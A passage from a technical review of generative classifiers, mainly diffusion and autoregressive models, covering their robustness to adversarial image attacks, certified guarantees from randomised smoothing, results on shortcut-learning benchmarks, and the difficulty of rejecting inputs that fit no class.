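Mackowiak and colleagues report that their classifiers were far easier to explain than ordinary feed-forward networks and far more robust in some respects, even without special measures. They also acknowledge that some problems remain, and adversarial examples are one of them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the invertible networks did not fully prevent an attack by Carlini and Wagner on ImageNet, although this attack is designed more to find small changes than to succeed as often as possible.

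### The results side by side

The table lists the main results for classifiers on pretrained features. PGD and the single-step attack used gradients through the classifier, but only the re-evaluation of GBZ adapted the attack to how the classifier computes its scores. It was also the only evaluation that tried to evade a detector.

| Classifier | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack and limit | Accuracy under attack | Adapted to the full system? |
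|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBY, convolutional features | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | PGD, 0.02 | 27% | No |
| GBZ, convolutional features | CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | PGD, 0.02 | 38% | No |
| GBZ, re-evaluated in 2020 | CIFAR-10 | about 92% | Adapted gradient attack, about 0.03 | below 5% | Yes |
| Hybrid of Zhao and colleagues, earlier layer | CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | PGD, 0.1 (distance unclear) | about 50% | No |
| The same hybrid, earlier layer | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | Single gradient step, up to 0.2 | above 60% | No |
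| The same hybrid, later layer | Tiny-ImageNet | 69.4% | None | – | – |

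## Diffusion and autoregressive models as classifiers

Most of the fixes for natural images worked around weak generative models of photographs. Diffusion models generate far better photographs than VAEs or flows, and they can classify images without using features from a discriminative network.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, one mixes an image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get

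$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

where the level $t$ runs from almost no noise to almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ receives the noisy image, the noise level and the label, and has to predict the noise. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

The errors of these predictions give an ELBO. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, write it as

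$$\log p_\theta(x|y) \geq -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\big] + C,$$

with a weight $w_t$ for each noise level and a small constant $C$ that they ignore. A diffusion classifier works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image at some level $t$.
2. For each candidate label, let the network predict the noise and record the squared error.
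3. Repeat for many noise levels, average the errors for each label and choose the label with the lowest average.

In a diffusion model, the noisy image serves as the latent code. Adding noise is a fixed procedure, so the model needs neither a trained encoder, which could be fooled, nor a search for the code.

Most diffusion classifiers set $w_t = 1$, which replaces the bound with a different average. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, note that this average labels images considerably better than the true ELBO. The score that labels images best is therefore not the one that best estimates the likelihood.

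### One pixel under two labels

The top-left pixel in the four-pixel example has a brightness of 0.6. We assume it averages 0.8 in sevens and 0.1 in ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both classes. In this example, noise is added without scaling the brightness, so $\alpha_t = 1$.

The best guess at the clean pixel is a weighted average of the noisy pixel and the class average. The noisy pixel's weight is $0.1^2/(0.1^2 + \sigma_t^2)$, which is 80% at $\sigma_t = 0.05$, 50% at 0.1 and 10% at 0.3. The squared error in the predicted noise equals the squared difference between the true pixel and the guess, divided by $\sigma_t^2$.

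| $\sigma_t$ | Noise added | Noisy pixel | Guess for 7 | Error for 7 | Guess for 1 | Error for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 2.56 | 0.54 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 9.00 |
| 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
| Average | | | | **1.10** | | **4.13** |

The image gets the label 7. The 1 has the lower error in the first row, but only by chance. Noise of −0.05 would have given errors of 0 for the 7 and 7.84 for the 1, so a single noisy copy is unreliable.

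Scoring every class on the same noisy copies of the image also helps, because no class then gets easier noise by chance. With this change, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, needed only about eight noise levels to keep their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### What it costs

A classifier that uses $T$ noise levels and $K$ classes needs $T \times K$ network evaluations per image. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the full procedure took 9.76 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for a discriminative network. Using fewer noise levels hardly affected the accuracy on clean images but made the classifier much easier to attack.

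With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the usual 100 to 250 evaluations per class, classifying one photograph would take 100,000 to 250,000 evaluations. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes an earlier diffusion classifier that reduced this number by making 25 evaluations for every class and then 250 for each of the five best, which still adds up to 26,250 evaluations.

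### Accurate on CIFAR-10 and defenceless

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) reported the first strong result on photographs in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*. Lukas Schott had also led the work on ABS. The group first considered one model per class, as in ABS, but training was unstable and each model overfitted its tenth of the data, so they trained a single diffusion model with the label as an input.

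They did not score images with the noise-prediction errors. A diffusion model can also remove noise through a smooth, deterministic transformation between the image and a noise code of the same size. This transformation gives a likelihood as a flow with infinitely many small steps would.

Likelihood training did not have to sacrifice accuracy when the model was good enough. The classifier labelled 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network. It needed only 3.11 bits per dimension, whereas the flow of Fetaya and colleagues with 84.0% accuracy needed 3.53.

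The model also gave blended photographs a lower likelihood than the originals, on average over 500 pairs, so it did not have the failure that Fetaya and colleagues had found in flows. But a PGD attack made it misclassify all 216 test images, both at an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255 (eight brightness steps per value) and at an $L_2$ distance of 0.5. The sample was small because each gradient took about 90 minutes to compute, but its size hardly matters when accuracy is 0%.

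This rules out one explanation of why generative classifiers for photographs are fragile, since a model can handle blends properly and still have no robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two others. The first is that Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity for digits but a poor one for photographs. The second is that robustness may require a short latent code, and their model's code is as long as the image.

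The results on ordinary corruptions were also modest. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. Excluding the three kinds of noise, it was 75.7%, compared with 80.2%. The advantage on noise is expected for a model trained to remove noise, but it did not extend to the other corruptions.

### The claim of 75.67%

Two years later, Chen and colleagues reported the opposite result for a classifier that scores each class by a diffusion model's noise-prediction errors. Their full system, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), first adjusts the image with five gradient steps that make it easier to denoise without a label, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. This is meant to move an altered image back to where the model is accurate. RDC then classifies the adjusted image.

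The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, changed the images by up to 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or up to 0.5 in $L_2$. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Both adversarially trained networks also learned from images generated by a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | StAdv | Seconds per image |
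|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in $L_\infty$ | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training in $L_2$ | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% | 0.01 |
| Score-based classifier of 2021 | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.78 |
| Diffusion classifier without adjustment | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% | 9.76 |
| RDC, fast version | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 1.43 |
| RDC, slow version | 88.2% | 80.1% | 84.8% | – | 9.86 |

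The fast version predicts the noise for all ten labels in one pass. When Chen and colleagues trained such a network in the usual way, its ten predictions were almost identical and it classified only 60% of images correctly. They instead trained it to imitate the original diffusion model.

Without the adjustment, the classifier still did much better under attack than the score-based one, probably because the two score images differently. The score-based classifier computes a more exact likelihood, but its deterministic transformation follows one path that depends on the exact pixels, so small changes can build up along it. The noise-prediction score averages over many noisy copies of the image, and a small change to the image makes little difference to a copy with much larger random noise.

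Chen and colleagues also claim that their methods beat earlier ones by over 30 percentage points on average. Most of this margin comes from StAdv. The plain diffusion classifier had exactly the same accuracy under StAdv as without an attack. It may be immune, but an attack that never succeeds is weak evidence of that. Averaged over $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ alone, the fast version of RDC had 78.9% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network had 70.3%.

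In $L_\infty$, the lead was 4.8 points. With 512 images, each of the two figures has a standard error of about two points, so the lead could be partly due to chance. Under $L_2$ changes, the network trained against them did better than the fast version of RDC and as well as the slow one.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

An exact attack on RDC has to compute gradients through the five adjustment steps, which takes too much memory. When computing gradients, Chen and colleagues instead treated the adjustment as if it left the image unchanged. They could check this approximation only with a single adjustment step, where the exact attack lowered accuracy to 69.5% and the approximate one lowered it to 69.9%. This suggests that the approximation is adequate for one step, but it may be worse for five.

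Another attack was also designed to make the altered image easy to denoise, so that the adjustment would leave it unchanged. It was slightly weaker and left an accuracy of 77.5%. A third attack, which copies the class scores of a clean image from another class, left an accuracy of 90.0%. This is marginally higher than the accuracy without any attack, so the third attack evidently did not work.

The adjustment probably owes much of its measured robustness to randomness. Each step of it uses one randomly chosen noise level to estimate how easy the image is to denoise. When an ordinary discriminative network labelled the adjusted images, robust accuracy was 71.7%. It fell to 2.3% when each step used all the noise levels, which estimates the same quantity far more precisely. With a diffusion classifier as the last stage, however, the precise version still reached 73.2%, so the diffusion classifier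 does seem to add some robustness.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that their attacks did not fail simply because of randomness. Gradients computed repeatedly for the same image pointed in nearly the same direction, and the fast network's robust accuracy was 0% when they trained it with an ordinary classification loss.

Tests of a related defence, DiffPure, give reason for caution. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean an image before a discriminative network labels it. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% at the same $L_\infty$ distance, but Chen and colleagues lowered this to 44.53% with exact gradients, and *ADBM* (2024) obtained 45.83% with its own attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of such tests to the models' internal randomness and the computation needed for full gradients, which are also problems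 for RDC.

No independent team appears to have published an attack on RDC. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) also reports high robustness on CIFAR-10, for a classifier built on the image generator Stable Diffusion and trained further with the correct labels. But that is a different defence, tested by its own designers, so the result does not settle whether independent attacks would lower the figure reported for RDC.

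Chen and colleagues also calculated that an optimal diffusion model would have a robust accuracy of 100%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because their optimal model has the lowest possible error on a set that includes the test images. In effect, it has memorised them. With a single stored image $m_y$ per class, its error would be

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\lVert x - m_y \rVert_2^2,$$

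and the classifier would simply choose the nearest stored image. An $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in $L_2$, which is apparently too little to bring it closer to photographs of another class than to its own original. The result says little about new photographs.

### Certificates for noisy images

The 2024 paper by the same team replaced some of this uncertainty with proofs. As in randomised smoothing, the added noise limits how far a small change to the image can shift the average error. This guarantees that the plain diffusion classifier's prediction will stay the same, but only within a small $L_2$ distance of the image. That distance averaged 0.156 and can never exceed 0.39. A change of 0.156 spread evenly over a whole CIFAR-10 image is less than one brightness step per value.

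To get larger guarantees, Chen and colleagues applied randomised smoothing itself. They extended the ELBO to images that are already noisy and took a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each test image. If the winning class has a share of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

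The table shows the share of 512 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated distance. DensePure removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses a discriminative network.

| Guaranteed $L_2$ distance | Smoothed diffusion classifier | DensePure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% |

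Unlike the bound for ABS, these guarantees do not depend on a search finding the best code. They hold with high statistical confidence against any attack within the distance.

They don't confirm the 75.67%, though, because an $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 can have an $L_2$ norm of 1.74, well beyond every distance in the table, and because the certified classifier is not RDC. Much of the guarantee also comes from the voting, which works with any classifier that can handle noisy images. The diffusion model contributes good accuracy on those images without separate training.

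With 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, 10,000 votes take 100 million network evaluations per image. (Chen and colleagues give a billion, ten times what their formula gives.) For ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they quickly eliminated unlikely classes and used only 1,000 votes. They certified 46.3% of images at a distance of 0.25, against 37.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

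### Adversarial training since 2023

The adversarially trained network that scored 70.9% was the best of its kind when Chen and colleagues made their comparison in 2023. Researchers have had more than three years to improve on it, so a 4.8-point lead over it does not establish a lead over current adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) states that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training.

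That paper uses diffusion models differently, adding synthetic images from a diffusion model to adversarial training and training the discriminative network's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. The combination improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Classifying an image takes one forward pass, because the diffusion model is needed only for training. Unless a diffusion classifier turns out to be much more robust, this is a far more practical way to use a diffusion model.

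### Shape, texture and extra data

These classifiers are of interest for their shape bias as well as their robustness to attacks. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found that generative classifiers rely more on shape, as people do, while standard discriminative networks tend to rely on texture. If a picture has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, a shape-biased classifier labels it a cat.

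The cause of this preference is less clear. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, point out that the large generators in such experiments had trained on much more data than the usual classifiers. Training with noise might also matter, since noise destroys fine texture before outlines. Separating the effect of generative classification from that of extra data requires training both kinds of classifier on the same images.

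### Five tests of shortcut learning

Li, Kumar and Pathak did this for shortcuts, which are features that usually go with a label in the training data but don't define it. They used five standard benchmarks:

- Waterbirds: telling waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matches the bird.
- CelebA: deciding whether a person has blond hair, with very few blond men in the training data.
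- Camelyon17: classifying microscope images of tissue from a hospital that supplied no training images.
- FMoW: classifying satellite images from another period, scored on the region with the lowest accuracy.
- CivilComments: recognising toxic online comments, scored on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy.

For the four image benchmarks, they trained diffusion models and scored each image by its noise-prediction errors. For the comments, they trained an autoregressive language model, which predicts each word or word fragment (token) from those before it. A special token for the class comes first, and

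$$\log p(x|y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y).$$

This gives the exact likelihood under a class in a single pass.

The discriminative baselines were ordinary training and three methods meant to reduce shortcuts. Two of these methods find the training examples that a first network gets wrong and focus training on them. The third balances the classes. All classifiers were trained from scratch and tuned without knowledge of how the test data would shift. In the table, "usual" means test data like the training data, and each baseline figure is the best of the four.

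| Benchmark | Usual, best baseline | Usual, generative | Shifted, best baseline | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under all five shifts, but by very different margins. The improvement was very large on Waterbirds and half a point on CelebA, which could easily be chance. On CivilComments, their accuracy was 3.3 points higher for the worst group but 10.8 points lower on ordinary comments.

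On Waterbirds and FMoW, the classifiers did better on both usual and shifted data, and their shifted accuracy was about what one would predict for a discriminative network with the same usual accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, their shifted accuracy was higher than that prediction. Only the CelebA and CivilComments results suggest that the classifiers depend less on shortcuts than discriminative networks with the same usual accuracy.

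### Why the training signal lasts longer

Suppose the background identifies the bird in 95% of training photographs. A discriminative network can classify these correctly from the background alone. Its loss on them then falls close to zero, so they teach it almost nothing more about beaks or feathers, and it may memorise the remaining 5%. A generative model still has to describe the beak in every photograph.

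Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly individual examples still affected the model during training. Majority examples quickly stopped affecting the discriminative classifier, while majority and minority examples kept affecting the generative classifier to a similar degree, and their effect grew slightly.

They also tested other explanations. A language model trained both to predict the comments without a label and to classify them had 35.4% accuracy on the worst group, no better than the 35.7% from training on classification alone. The generative classifier with the same architecture had 61.4%. Larger discriminative networks did not help on the image benchmarks either.

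A more serious complication is that the diffusion models worked on images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. Replacing this encoder with a simple compression method fitted to each benchmark's own images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8%. The authors conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect. That seems fair across the benchmarks, but on Waterbirds the lead over the best baseline shrank by more than a third, though it remained large.

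### When the generative classifier also takes the shortcut

A simple case shows when generative training helps. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. A core feature is $y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, and a shortcut feature equals $y$ in 90% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Li, Kumar and Pathak also added about a thousand features of pure noise and compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that models both classes as Gaussians with the same covariance.

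If we ignore the noise features, linear discriminant analysis weights each feature by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class. The shortcut's weight is $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$.

| $s$ | Weight of core feature | Weight of shortcut | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 63% |

These figures, calculated for unlimited data, match the pattern in the experiments. When the core feature was reliable, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. With $s = 0.6$, the generative classifier was worse than logistic regression on both usual and shifted data.

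So a generative classifier relies more on features that vary little within a class, whether or not they define the class. This helps to reconcile the shortcut results with the earlier example of a ship labeled "frog" because of a green hillside. If green backgrounds varied less across frog images than any feature of the frogs did, a generative classifier would rely on the backgrounds too.

### Predicting images piece by piece

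Autoregressive models also work on images, once an encoder has turned each image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. As with text, one pass gives the likelihood under one class, so the classifier doesn't need to average over noisy copies.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* uses a model that first predicts a very coarse version of the picture and then adds detail at finer scales. The first five scales contain only 55 of the 680 tokens but are often enough to eliminate most classes. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the classifier used 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. But it was not as robust to shifted data.

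The paper also found that the tokens are unstable. Adding a little noise to the encoder's features changed 69% of the tokens, even though the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy versions improved accuracy. The instability could give an attacker an easy way to change the scores.

Most autoregressive models predict an image's tokens row by row from the top left. Sudakov and colleagues used a model that can predict them in any order, and averaged the log-likelihoods over several random orders, using the same orders for every class. On ImageNet, one random order gave an accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 70.1% for a model trained to go row by row. Averaging over five random orders gave 75.9%, and over twenty gave 76.9%. The log-likelihood from a single order seems to depend on a few parts of the object, while the average reflects more of its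 shape.

Averaging the likelihoods before taking the logarithm estimates $p(x|y)$ more directly, much like the score in deep Bayes, but it classified worse. As with the noise weights in diffusion models, the score that matched the training objective gave more accurate labels than the likelihood estimate, which is better in theory.

The next table compares the larger versions of their models with DINOv2, a discriminative model that first learned features without labels and then had a simple classifier trained on top. All the models were trained only on ImageNet.

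| Test images | Diffusion | Coarse to fine | Any order | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Artistic renditions | 40.2% | 25.9% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Sketches | 36.7% | 14.3% | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.5% | 5.1% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| JPEG compression | 66.1% | 35.3% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Difficult natural photographs | 15.3% | 8.3% | 23.3% | 34.5% |

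The any-order classifier beat the diffusion classifier in every row, with up to 25 times less computation. It came close to the discriminative network on ordinary photographs and did better on renditions and sketches, which keep shapes but change textures. The coarse-to-fine model did badly on all the shifted images, so being generative does not by itself make a classifier robust to them. The any-order classifier still needs 20,000 passes to label one ImageNet photograph when it uses twenty orders.

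### Labels without rejection

These systems choose the class with the best score, and their published procedures contain no rule for rejecting an image that fits none of the classes. Chen and colleagues state that RDC has no detector for adversarial examples. RDC also uses an ordinary softmax, so its output probabilities don't show when an image fits every class badly.

One could reject inputs whose average noise-prediction error exceeds a threshold, but several features that improve classification make this harder. Scoring every class on the same noisy copies helps because it cancels whatever makes an image hard to denoise under all labels, but a rejection rule would need to measure that shared difficulty. RDC adjusts any input to look more plausible before scoring it, so a detector would have to use the original image. An unweighted error is also no longer a bound on the likelihood.

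Good accuracy is no evidence that a threshold would work. Li, Kumar and Pathak show this by mixing every class model with the same unrelated distribution:

$$\tilde{p}(x|y) = \lambda\,p(x|y) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{other}}(x).$$

The added term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the ranking of the classes or the label assigned to any image. But if $\lambda$ is tiny and $p_{\text{other}}$ is a model of random noise, the classifier assigns high likelihood to noise and low likelihood to photographs.

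The most encouraging result for rejection is that Zimmermann and colleagues found lower likelihoods for blended photographs. However, they measured only average likelihoods and did not set a threshold, and the same model misclassified every image under attack. It would be worth testing whether the attacked images also had unusually low likelihoods, because a classifier that misclassifies every attacked image could still be useful if it rejected them.
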